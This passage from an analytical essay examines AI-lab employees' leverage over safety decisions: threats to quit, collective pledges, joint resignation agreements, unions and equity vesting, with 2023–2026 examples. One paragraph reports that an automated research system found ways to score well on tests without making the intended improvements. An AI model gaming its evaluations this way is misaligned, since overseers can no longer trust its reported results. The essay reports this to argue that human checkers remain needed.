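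The threat was easy to believe because the signatories had very little to lose by leaving. They said Microsoft had promised to offer all of them jobs, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had already taken on Altman and Brockman. Other companies also wanted OpenAI's staff, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) named the head of Salesforce among those competing for them. In the model's terms, $p$ was high and $L$ was almost the whole company.

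Employees also had financial reasons to want Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that they were in the middle of selling their shares to investors, in a sale due to close in early December. Fortune also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. Staff who threatened to leave over safety would usually have a financial reason not to, since they would be risking their shares to stop something that might make those shares more valuable.

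OpenAI's most senior people sided with the employees. Mira Murati, who had briefly been interim chief executive, signed the letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman and now regretted it. An executive who signs a letter makes it much safer for everyone below to sign, but people who object to a safety decision will normally be arguing against their own executives.

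Everyone also knew what had happened and could tell whether the board had met the demand to reinstate Altman as chief executive. But employees who think the company has weakened its testing will disagree about how much, and many of them won't have seen the tests.

The timing also helped, because the board could still reverse the dismissal when the letter came. Schelling used the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, as opposed to deterrence, which is meant to keep them from acting. Employees who learn that their company has crossed a red line can still use such a threat if the company can undo the decision, for example by cancelling a contract or withdrawing a model from customers. A company can't get a model's weights back once it has published them.

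A threat to leave over safety would lack most of these advantages. The OpenAI staff were also trying to restore a chief executive, not to enforce a safety commitment. The non-profit board they defeated was responsible for holding OpenAI to its mission. An employee whose red line was the board losing its power to dismiss the chief executive could reasonably have concluded that her colleagues had crossed it.

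### Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees pressed the company on ethical grounds to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 signed a petition and at least 13 resigned, according to Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down*. Google decided not to renew the contract.

Google was so large that losing thirteen people can't have done it much harm. But their resignations made it easier to believe that some of the 4,600 petition signers might follow, which fits Schelling's advice to prove a large threat with small steps. The resignations happened alongside the petition and a good deal of publicity, so nobody can say how much each contributed to Google's decision.

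The protest affected more than one contract. Google withdrew its bid for the Pentagon's cloud contract that October, citing the AI principles it had published after the protest (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). Maven also contributed to the Pentagon's hesitation about Google in March 2026, when one former official said that some in the administration worried the company might back out again. A reputation for staff resistance can therefore make a company less attractive to a customer years after those staff have left. The Pentagon's hesitation didn't prevent the April contract.

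Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business during the protest, thinks the staff had misunderstood Project Maven. She says in SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter* that it analysed recorded footage for purposes such as finding landmines, and that the Pentagon had ruled out fully automated offensive work. Palantir took over after Google left, and she says the programme then expanded to include the targeting that Google's contract had excluded. Greene was responsible for the contract, so she has an interest in this version. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes Maven as part of the military's process for choosing targets. If Greene is right about what came next, the staff changed Google's decision without stopping the use of AI that worried them.

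When Google signed its classified contract in 2026, all three terms of the model had changed to the staff's disadvantage. $B$ had probably grown. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, so Google could sign without standing out. If it refused, it risked the same treatment as Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google had withdrawn from the contest in February, but that was a far smaller step than refusing the Pentagon's terms for all AI suppliers.

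The threat was also less believable. Around 1,000 employees had signed the open letter by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously, compared with the 4,600 who had signed the Maven petition. Some staff didn't know about the letter, or even the contract, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating one. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said Google had learned from the earlier protest. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google also dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Engineers who wanted to move to another leading American lab had few choices too, since Anthropic was the only one of Google's main rivals that had refused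 the terms.

Laura Nolan added that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees. This affects $L$ as well as $p$, because when many engineers are looking for work, a company can replace people more cheaply and its employees have more to fear from resigning.

Pressure did have some effect at OpenAI that spring. Its own Pentagon contract led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI then said it had agreed changes, including an explicit ban on using its systems to spy on Americans. The customers may have mattered more than the employees. OpenAI had also announced the deal, so people knew what to object to, and it could still change the terms.

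### Whose departure matters

Turner ranked Dean above a hundred ordinary engineers because he thought that a few people who are hard to replace drive the work of each AI team. Ten such people might be enough to change Google's decision, and Dean alone might be enough. With a small group, the company also has fewer people to win over with bonuses.

The market for researchers supports the idea that a few are worth far more than the rest. In 2024, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from the start-up Character.ai, in a deal that brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped to build one of Google's early chatbots. In June 2026, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, attributes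 a fall of more than 5 per cent in Google's shares to the news. That is a huge sum for a company of Google's size, but it doesn't measure what the two men were worth, because investors may have taken the departures as a sign that Google was falling behind, and prices can move for other reasons on the same day. The $2.7 billion is a better guide, although it also paid for the technology and other staff.

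Neither man gave a public reason for leaving, so their departures show what a star is worth but not whether a threat to leave over ethics would work. Kahn doubts they left for money, since both were already rich. If he is right, a bonus may be less likely to keep a star than an ordinary engineer, because the money would matter less to the star.

Dean also left Google in August 2026. The news came out minutes after Hassabis told staff that he was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. Nolan's account of that week gives no reason for Dean's departure. Turner had hoped that Google's leaders would fear this loss, but it came only after they had signed the contract.

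This suggests a correction to the model. Some of the people who threaten to leave would have gone anyway, and the company should count only the difference that crossing the line makes. If $r$ is the chance that someone would leave even if the company respected her line, it crosses when

$$B > (p - r)L$$

The leader in the table had a $p$ of 25 per cent, which was enough to stop the company. But if there was already a 10 per cent chance that she would leave for a rival anyway, the extra expected loss falls to 90 million and the company goes ahead. When leading researchers change employers as often as they did in 2026, managers can tell themselves that they will probably lose a protester soon whatever they do. But a lab that has just lost several leaders may find the next departure more damaging, which raises $L$.

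Even a little-known safety researcher may be briefly hard to replace if she runs a test that the company has promised to complete before a launch. If her departure would delay the launch by a month, $L$ includes a month's revenue. After the launch, $L$ may fall to little more than the cost of hiring someone else. Some safety researchers also have leverage because their presence helps customers, officials or new recruits trust the company. If one of these researchers leaves, $L$ depends mostly on whether they explain why.

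### When AI does more of the research

If AI systems can take over the work of the people who leave, $L$ falls. Suppose that with these systems, the remaining staff could do two-thirds of the fifty engineers' work. The loss from their departure would fall from 150 million to 50 million, and the company would go ahead with a decision worth 100 million even if all fifty were certain to resign.

Some staff think automation is already weakening threats to leave. Laura Nolan said that companies want to move money into AI and believe it may be able to replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry, which made it harder to repeat the pressure that ended Maven. Neither measured the effect, but managers' belief that engineers are replaceable would be enough to weaken a threat, even if that belief turned out to be wrong.

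There is some evidence that AI can do part of the work. Kahn describes a system from the start-up Recursive Superintelligence that proposed its own improvements, designed and ran the experiments, and kept what worked. On one set of 235 tasks, which were to speed up small calculations that AI chips perform, it cut processing time by 18 per cent. The company said its system worked best when a goal was well defined, measurable and quick to check. Much of engineering has goals like that, but deciding what a lab should work on does not.

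The distinction matters for leaders such as Dean. Three DeepMind engineers blamed delays to Google's main model in 2026 on the company's failure to prioritize coding, which one of them traced to the previous summer. If one mistaken priority can set a lab back a year, people who set priorities well become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks below them, at least until AI can do that too. One DeepMind engineer was also still working 60-hour weeks in August 2026, which suggests that the company still needed its staff.

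Recursive's experiments also suggest that the people who check the work may remain hard to replace. The system found ways to score well on the tests without making the intended improvements. The company had to change how it measured success, and it expected the problem to continue. A lab that automates more of its research will need people who can tell real results from false ones, and some of them will be safety staff. Their leverage depends on managers caring whether the results are real, since managers who care only about a fast launch might be glad to see them go.

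An engineer who counts on her threat to influence the company should therefore re-estimate her $L$ whenever she reviews her red lines. A condition she wrote in 2024, when her team would have struggled without her, may still give her a good reason to leave but no longer give the company much reason to change its decision.

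## Can staff commit to leave together?

In the earlier example, fifty engineers could stop a decision worth 100 million dollars, but only if managers expected two-thirds of them to leave. An engineer who thinks the other forty-nine will stay has good reason to stay too, since she would lose shares by resigning and change nothing. If she thought forty would go with her, she might well go. All fifty could be willing to leave together and still stay, because each is waiting for the others.

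The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of waiting in a 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. In his example, a hundred people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins her, then the person with a threshold of 2 joins them, and soon all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows.

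An observer would think the first crowd was much angrier than the second, though ninety-nine of the hundred people are the same. So if one researcher resigns in protest and her colleagues stay, this is weak evidence that they don't share her view. Several may have been willing to follow her if one more person had resigned.

The second crowd could still act together if everyone moved at once, because each person would then have ninety-nine others acting with them, enough for even the most cautious. They could arrange this with a conditional pledge, a promise to act that binds only if enough others make the same promise, so nobody has to go first. Economists call this an assurance contract.

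Crowdfunding sites work the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. But a site can collect the money itself, while people who sign a conditional pledge must still choose to resign once enough colleagues have signed. The pledge removes the fear of acting alone, but a signer may still be tempted to let others leave, since sixty resignations will hurt the company whether or not she adds her own.

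### The conditional pledge of May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the LessWrong forum in May 2026, proposes an industry-wide pledge. Signers would promise to "walk away from" their work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab sign. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signers could do this by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. They would not have to resign, though they could lose their jobs.

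Unlike Hatfield-Dodds's red lines, this pledge doesn't depend on what the company does. Only the number of signatures matters, so a lab could keep every promise it had made and still lose researchers for K months. The pledge suits people who object more to the race between labs than to anything their own employer has done. The proposer took the idea partly from biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life, which they had pioneered, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe, though those biologists weren't walking away from a product their employers were selling.

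The proposer would begin with a survey asking lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. If enough people found some version acceptable, a secure website would collect signatures. Signers would give their real names and prove that they worked at one of the labs. The site would keep the names secret until every lab had reached N, then publish them. Until then, it would show a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", so that signers could prepare as the counts approached N. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would be expected to if they left the lab.

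The proposer's initial list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signatures at each lab reassures signers that their own company won't be the only one to lose staff, but it also makes the pledge hard to trigger. If each lab had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it about 21 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent each, the figure falls to about 3 per cent. The chances wouldn't really be independent, since a rising count at one lab would encourage people at another. That would improve the odds, but the lab with the least willing staff could still block the pledge for everyone.

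A lab's managers could also cheat, because the condition counts signatures rather than people who have stopped work. They could ask N loyal employees to sign, set off a walkout at six rivals and keep their own lab running. Publishing the names would let journalists check whether signers had stopped work, but only after the walkout had started. It would be safer for signers to commit to one month at a time, and to continue only if there was evidence that signers at every lab had stopped.

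The proposer thinks the pledge would be useful even if it failed. Many signatures would show that researchers are worried enough to make a sacrifice, and too few would show that the industry can't be left to regulate itself. The second inference is weaker, because a low count might mean that researchers are afraid for their jobs, that they doubt the pledge would work, or that they aren't very worried. The count alone wouldn't show which. The survey would be better evidence because it asks people for their reasons.

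### The joint resignation agreement

A second design from 2026 keeps the red lines. Its proposer began with a researcher who tells her manager what would make her quit, watches the company do it, and realises that her threat will change nothing now and will be less convincing next time. Under the design, many employees of one company would sign the same list of red lines, promising to resign if the company crossed any of them. The shared text matters because managers can weigh one list with two hundred signatures against a decision far more easily than two hundred slightly different lists.

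A third party would collect the signatures in confidence and tell the company how many there were. It might also judge whether the company had crossed a line. Outsiders could learn from the number too. A company that really cared about safety might welcome a high count, since its staff would be accepting a sacrifice to show that they cared as well. If everybody at a self-described safety company knew about the agreement and nobody signed, outsiders could reasonably doubt that the company was committed to safety.

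Signers would have to trust the third party with their names, though encryption can reduce how much. The proposer pointed to Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that contacts a lawyer only when more than a set number of people have named the same person. A standard way to build such a threshold is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose two signatures should open a file, and the key to the file is the number 7. Choose a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as $f(x) = 7 + 3x$, and give one signer the point (1, 10) and the other the point (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and read off the key. Either of them alone has a single point, and lines through it can meet the axis anywhere, so she learns nothing. For a threshold of $k$ signatures, the line becomes a curve

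$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

where $s$ is the key. Any $k$ points fix the curve and $k-1$ points do not. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that partial information doesn't leak.) If $s$ unlocks the list of names, nobody can read the list until enough people have signed. Somebody still has to hand out the points, check that each signer is a real employee, and act when the file opens.

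### Finding a line that enough people will sign

The proposer thought the wording of the red lines would be the hardest part. Crossing a line has to show real danger, but it has to happen early enough for mass resignation to help. Employees won't give up millions of dollars in shares because a model behaved badly in a test, and managers know that.

A group has more trouble with this than one person does. Suppose an agreement needs fifty signatures from a hundred safety staff. Five would resign over a late risk report, thirty over a release without the promised tests, and seventy over a serious accident that the company concealed. Only an agreement to resign over a concealed accident would get enough signatures, and by then the harm has happened. The group could promise smaller acts in response to the earlier events. Fifty people might promise to stop work on a launch until the company finishes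 its tests, even though only thirty would resign over the missing tests. As with Schelling's smaller threats, managers would see early on whether the group keeps its word.

The proposer expected a company that didn't care about safety to search the text for ways to continue without technically crossing a line. A shared text makes this easier because one loophole releases everyone. A hundred private lists would have different loopholes, but managers could hardly read them all, let alone weigh them. A third party could apply the purpose of the line instead of its wording, though the proposer conceded that this might only pass the difficulty to someone else. Alternatively, the signers could decide by secret ballot, with a two-thirds vote needed to declare a line crossed. They know the facts better than an outsider would, but anyone who no longer wanted to resign could vote no.

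### Paying a coalition to dissolve

Companies can pay people to stay, and this breaks a conditional agreement more easily than a set of separate promises. Suppose crossing the line is worth 100 million dollars to the company, each engineer's departure would cost it 3 million, and each engineer would accept 5 million to stay. If 42 engineers will leave whatever the others do, crossing the line would cost the company 126 million in departures. Bonuses wouldn't help, because each would cost more than the loss it prevented, so the company respects the line.

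Now suppose that the agreement binds only while at least forty people remain in it. The company pays three of them $5 million each to leave. With 39 left, the agreement lapses, and the company crosses the line and comes out $85 million ahead. The table shows how this changes with more signatories. All figures are invented, and amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Signatories, with forty needed | Loss if all leave | People the company must pay | Cost of the bonuses | Gain from crossing, after bonuses |
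|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 126 | 3 | 15 | 85 |
| 50 | 150 | 11 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 180 | 21 | 105 | −5 |

With sixty signatories, the bonuses would cost the company more than it would gain. A group should therefore keep recruiting well after it reaches its minimum, although that is when signers are most likely to relax. It could instead hold signers to the agreement once forty had signed, even if others later dropped out. Each bonus would then stop only one person from leaving, but signers would no longer be protected from leaving in a group of only ten.

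Keeping the names secret helps, because the company doesn't know whom to pay. If it had two hundred engineers and offered each of them $5 million, it would spend a billion dollars to gain 100 million. But a general pay rise may cost less if it only has to persuade people who are already hesitating. In 2017, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* recounts from press reports that Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff. They stayed, though the money may not have been the deciding factor, since Hassabis also came to prefer earning trust inside Google.

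### Secrecy and its costs

Secrecy has a drawback for the signers too. Managers who hear that 42 unnamed people have signed can't tell whether the list includes anyone as hard to replace as Jeff Dean was, so they can't estimate what they would lose. The third party could report how many signers lead teams, but at a small lab that might reveal who they are.

Checking identities also creates a risk of exposure. The proposer of the conditional pledge found no entirely safe way to verify a work email address without the employer learning about it. Showing a payslip to a lawyer would leave no trace on the company's systems, but checking payslips for thousands of people in several countries would be slow.

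The third party needs even more care if it will judge whether the company has crossed a line, since it may then need inside information. In October 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, wrote that the accusations now seemed to be false and that OpenAI had most likely punished people who were merely close to a leak. Whoever is right, a signer who sends evidence to an outside judge could be fired before the agreement required her to quit. A body that only counts signatures carries much less of this risk because it needs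 no company secrets, but it would only work for red lines that anybody can check from published facts.

### Labs that carry on

An agreement within one company can't stop its rivals, so the conditional pledge tries to include their staff too. Chinese labs are the hardest to include. The proposer expected their researchers to face closer government scrutiny, have fewer precedents for collective action, and perhaps suffer consequences beyond losing a job. Signatories' names would also become public on the day the pledge took effect, which is a much greater risk for these researchers. The proposer asked whether Western researchers would still sign if the Chinese labs were left out, but had no answer.

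A commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs he trusted less, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. On those figures, if the leading labs stopped completely and the others continued at their usual pace, the leaders would be level or still ahead after two months, but seven to ten months behind after a year. So signers could leave out the Chinese labs if K were short. But a short pause would give safety researchers little time, and its main use would be to get governments' attention.

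The same commenter worried that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow the labs less than its organisers hoped. The proposer replied that labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that researchers might not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of rival labs have already signed a public statement together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By Willison's account, it eventually had 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.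 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the statement's aim as help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Signing it in July did not require anyone to decide whether that was already necessary. The statement did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. It was addressed to a government, not to the signatories' employers. It named no event that would make them leave and promised no action. Signatories could go on training larger models without breaking their word, which is presumably one reason so many executives signed.

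The statement could still help someone organising a real pledge. People's willingness to act depends on what they believe about their colleagues. Each of the 1,200 now knows that many others share some of her concern, though not how many would give up anything for it.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported on 2 October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. More than two dozen people later told Axios that researchers and executives disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, and some researchers had called for a pause in training. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was helping employees who wanted to organise.

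### Unions in the United States

A union seems the obvious way for staff to combine their separate threats to quit, since it already has a legal form and some protection against retaliation, but American technology workers rarely join one. In 2025, unions represented 4.4 per cent of workers in computer occupations, compared with 11.2 per cent of all workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

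The proposer of the joint resignation agreement first considered a union but saw several obstacles in American labour law. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Signing a military contract or releasing a model is a matter of business strategy, so the company doesn't have to bargain over it. The Act also excludes supervisors, who may include many research team leads, and these are often the people whose departure would hurt the company most.

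Strikes are risky as well. Since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over economic demands. The strikers go on a rehiring list, but their jobs may be gone. Workers who strike over an employer's unfair labour practices, such as illegal retaliation, have a right to return. Security guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorised a strike over unfair labour practices in September 2026, according to *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (The News International, 2026). The guards work for staffing agencies and had no part in the dispute over AI safety.

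Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, largely disagreed with this pessimism and persuaded the proposer that a union was more feasible than the original analysis suggested. The law offers some hope because a team leader isn't automatically a supervisor. The test is whether she can hire, fire, discipline or direct others using independent judgement, and many senior researchers who set a technical direction might not count as supervisors under it. A union could also reduce the financial loss from keeping a quitting condition by bargaining over things that are certainly open to negotiation, such as shares that continue to vest during a strike, severance, a strike fund, or protection against dismissal without good cause. A contract that let an employee keep her next year of shares if she resigned over a broken safety commitment would be about pay, and it would do more to support her red line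 than a safety clause that the company could refuse to discuss.

Automation may also bring safety closer to what a union can bargain over. Under current law, an employer must bargain about introducing AI simply to reduce labour costs, but not about changing the direction of its business, even if many people lose their jobs at once. A lab that automates its researchers' work could plausibly claim to be changing the direction of its business.

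Alexander thinks safety staff could avoid most of these rules. American law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more workers act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union or a ballot. He says an employer couldn't fire people for belonging to such a group or for planning demands together. Members could strike over anything, but would lose protection against dismissal if the issue was unrelated to their own working conditions. He doesn't think this matters much, because AI researchers are so hard to replace that firing dozens of them would hurt the company and make national news. He also lists safety issues that are workplace issues, including whistleblower protection and safety team staffing.

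His argument relies much more on leverage than on law, so it is strongest for people who could already win a concession by threatening to leave. The lack of legal protection matters a lot for the junior researcher whose departure would cost the company 2 million dollars. It might also matter to colleagues on work visas, whom any group would need if it wanted large numbers.

Alexander suggests that workers at different labs could make agreements that their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to adopt a model design that was harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask a staff group at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried. If the group said yes, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. He says that negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations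 between companies, though he admits that this example may be borderline legal, especially if the two chief executives seemed to have arranged it. Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design, but an agreement between two staff groups would give governments and other labs a concrete example to copy.

Some people who have talked to staff at the major labs object that employees are, on average, less worried about safety than their managers, so a union that represented its members faithfully might push for higher pay and faster launches. The 2023 OpenAI letter, which nearly all the staff signed to bring back Altman, is a reason to take this objection seriously. The objection is weaker against a voluntary group of people who already share a concern, which is the kind of group that Alexander and the joint resignation proposal both describe.

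### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Employees at Google DeepMind's London office have gone furthest in organising through a union. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members there who voted supported seeking recognition, according to *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026). The CWU asked Google to recognise it and a second union, Unite, within ten days. Workers wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026).

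Some of them were also considering "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue with minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice. Participants would give up far less than they would by resigning, since they would keep their salaries, shares and visas, so many more people might take part. Secrecy weakens the strike as a threat, however, because managers who see Gemini improving more slowly can't tell a strike from an ordinary setback and don't know what concession would end it. It also creates a legal problem in Britain, where unions have had to give employers ten days' notice of industrial action since February 2026, according to *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia* (2026), a Polish report on a strike ballot at the BBC. A secret strike could hardly meet that requirement, so the participants would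 probably have no legal protection.

On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but offered to meet them through Acas, the public mediation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks didn't satisfy the staff, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot on recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report in WIRED, quotes a CWU official complaining that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't.

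A vote among union members is weak evidence of how other staff will vote. Staff at the British offices of Rockstar Games, another employer of well-paid technical workers, rejected union recognition in November by 75.3 per cent to 24.7 per cent, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). That dispute was about ordinary employment matters and the ballot took place during the launch of the company's biggest game, so the result is an imperfect guide to DeepMind.

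New British rules make it easier for unions to reach staff. Google agreed in the autumn to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 employees. The agreement doesn't cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. This access could partly replace the internal mailing lists that Google closed after the Maven protests.

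By December, DeepMind's staff were expecting a ballot covering about 1,200 people. Organisers wanted a collective agreement that let staff refuse to work on certain projects, especially technology that would allow armies to automate killing without limits. According to employees' accounts in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), management's legal position was that a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If that is correct, staff could win the ballot and still have no right to bargain over the contracts that led them to organise. They would, however, have a recognised union that could ballot for a strike over the matters it could negotiate.

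Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing people and has avoided layoffs for years. Sofia Liguori, who had helped with the union drive before she resigned over the military contracts, thought Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT needed constant work and that the companies couldn't withstand a strike by the people who do it. She said she wasn't suggesting a strike was close.

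## What makes the commitment hard to carry out?

An employee who keeps a promise to resign puts her salary, shares and visa at risk, unlike a colleague on a research strike. If she also promised to explain why she left, she has to work out what she can legally say. She can foresee most of these problems when she sets her condition, and they are easier to reduce then than after the company has crossed her red line.

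### What the shares cost

Suppose a company grants a new employee 4,800 shares worth $100 each. On the usual four-year schedule, 1,200 vest after the first year (the "cliff") and 100 vest each month after that. The share price rises to $300 before she leaves.

| She leaves after | Shares kept | Value kept | Value given up | Value given up if the price had stayed at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | $0 | $1,440,000 | $480,000 |
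| 14 months | 1,400 | $420,000 | $1,020,000 | $340,000 |
| 30 months | 3,000 | $900,000 | $540,000 | $180,000 |

Even if she quit after 30 months, she would give up shares worth more than the whole grant was when she joined. The cliff also gives her a strong reason to delay quitting if the company crosses her line shortly before it. At 10 months, waiting another two would earn her shares worth $360,000, compared with $60,000 for the same wait at 14 months.

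Staff who quit can lose unvested shares. A rival lab may replace these with a grant of its own, so people who leave for a charity, a university or no job at all tend to lose the most. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI.

### Selling shares at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). An OpenAI executive said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also reduces how much money an employee loses by resigning early. With monthly vesting from the first day, the employee in the example would keep $300,000 instead of nothing after leaving at 10 months.

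She would still give up $1.14 million, and OpenAI's grants are often larger than the one in the example. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, puts stock-based pay at an average of about $1.5 million across OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees.

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, as 东方财富网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026) reported. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been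 pushed to 2027*, quotes Altman calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI's finance chief had told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Someone who leaves OpenAI before it lists may keep valuable shares but be unable to sell them to pay her rent.

Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its older grants are mostly options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that the finance chief's 2024 options followed the pattern in the example, with a one-year cliff and then monthly vesting for three years. Newer employees receive restricted stock units, which turn into shares. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most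 of these units required both four years of service and the listing. Until the listing, an employee could have worked for two years and still be waiting on an event she didn't control.

Staff who quit can lose large sums in unvested equity. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that on 30 September Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Had they all resigned that day, they would have given up the other $46 billion. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by that date, so at least four in five had worked there for 21 months or less. On a four-year schedule, those employees would have vested at most 44 per cent of their first grant.

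Staff could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 per cent after the company's first results, early in 2027. After that, most will have to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. The restriction has an advantage for someone with a quitting condition. She can't lawfully sell because of bad news that isn't public, and if she sold the day before resigning in protest, people would ask what she knew. Regular sales arranged months earlier avoid that suspicion and make her less financially dependent on the company each quarter.

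Vested options can also be hard to keep, because companies commonly give departing employees a limited time, often three months, to buy the shares before the options expire. Buying may create a tax bill before an employee can sell enough shares to pay it. She would benefit from finding out the deadline and the likely tax well before she has to decide whether to quit.

### Living as if the shares were worthless

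The simplest remedy is to live on much less than one's salary. An employee who takes home $190,000 a year after tax and spends $90,000 saves enough each year to live on for about thirteen months. If she spends $170,000, a year's savings would last about six weeks. Savings don't replace the shares she gives up, but they let her leave without having another job, as Turner did.

A staff member can treat unvested shares as though they didn't exist, and never take on a mortgage or school fees that only those shares could cover. Carlsmith similarly plans to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments at a level where he could comfortably leave Anthropic, and would also be comfortable if its shares, and AI shares in general, lost their value.

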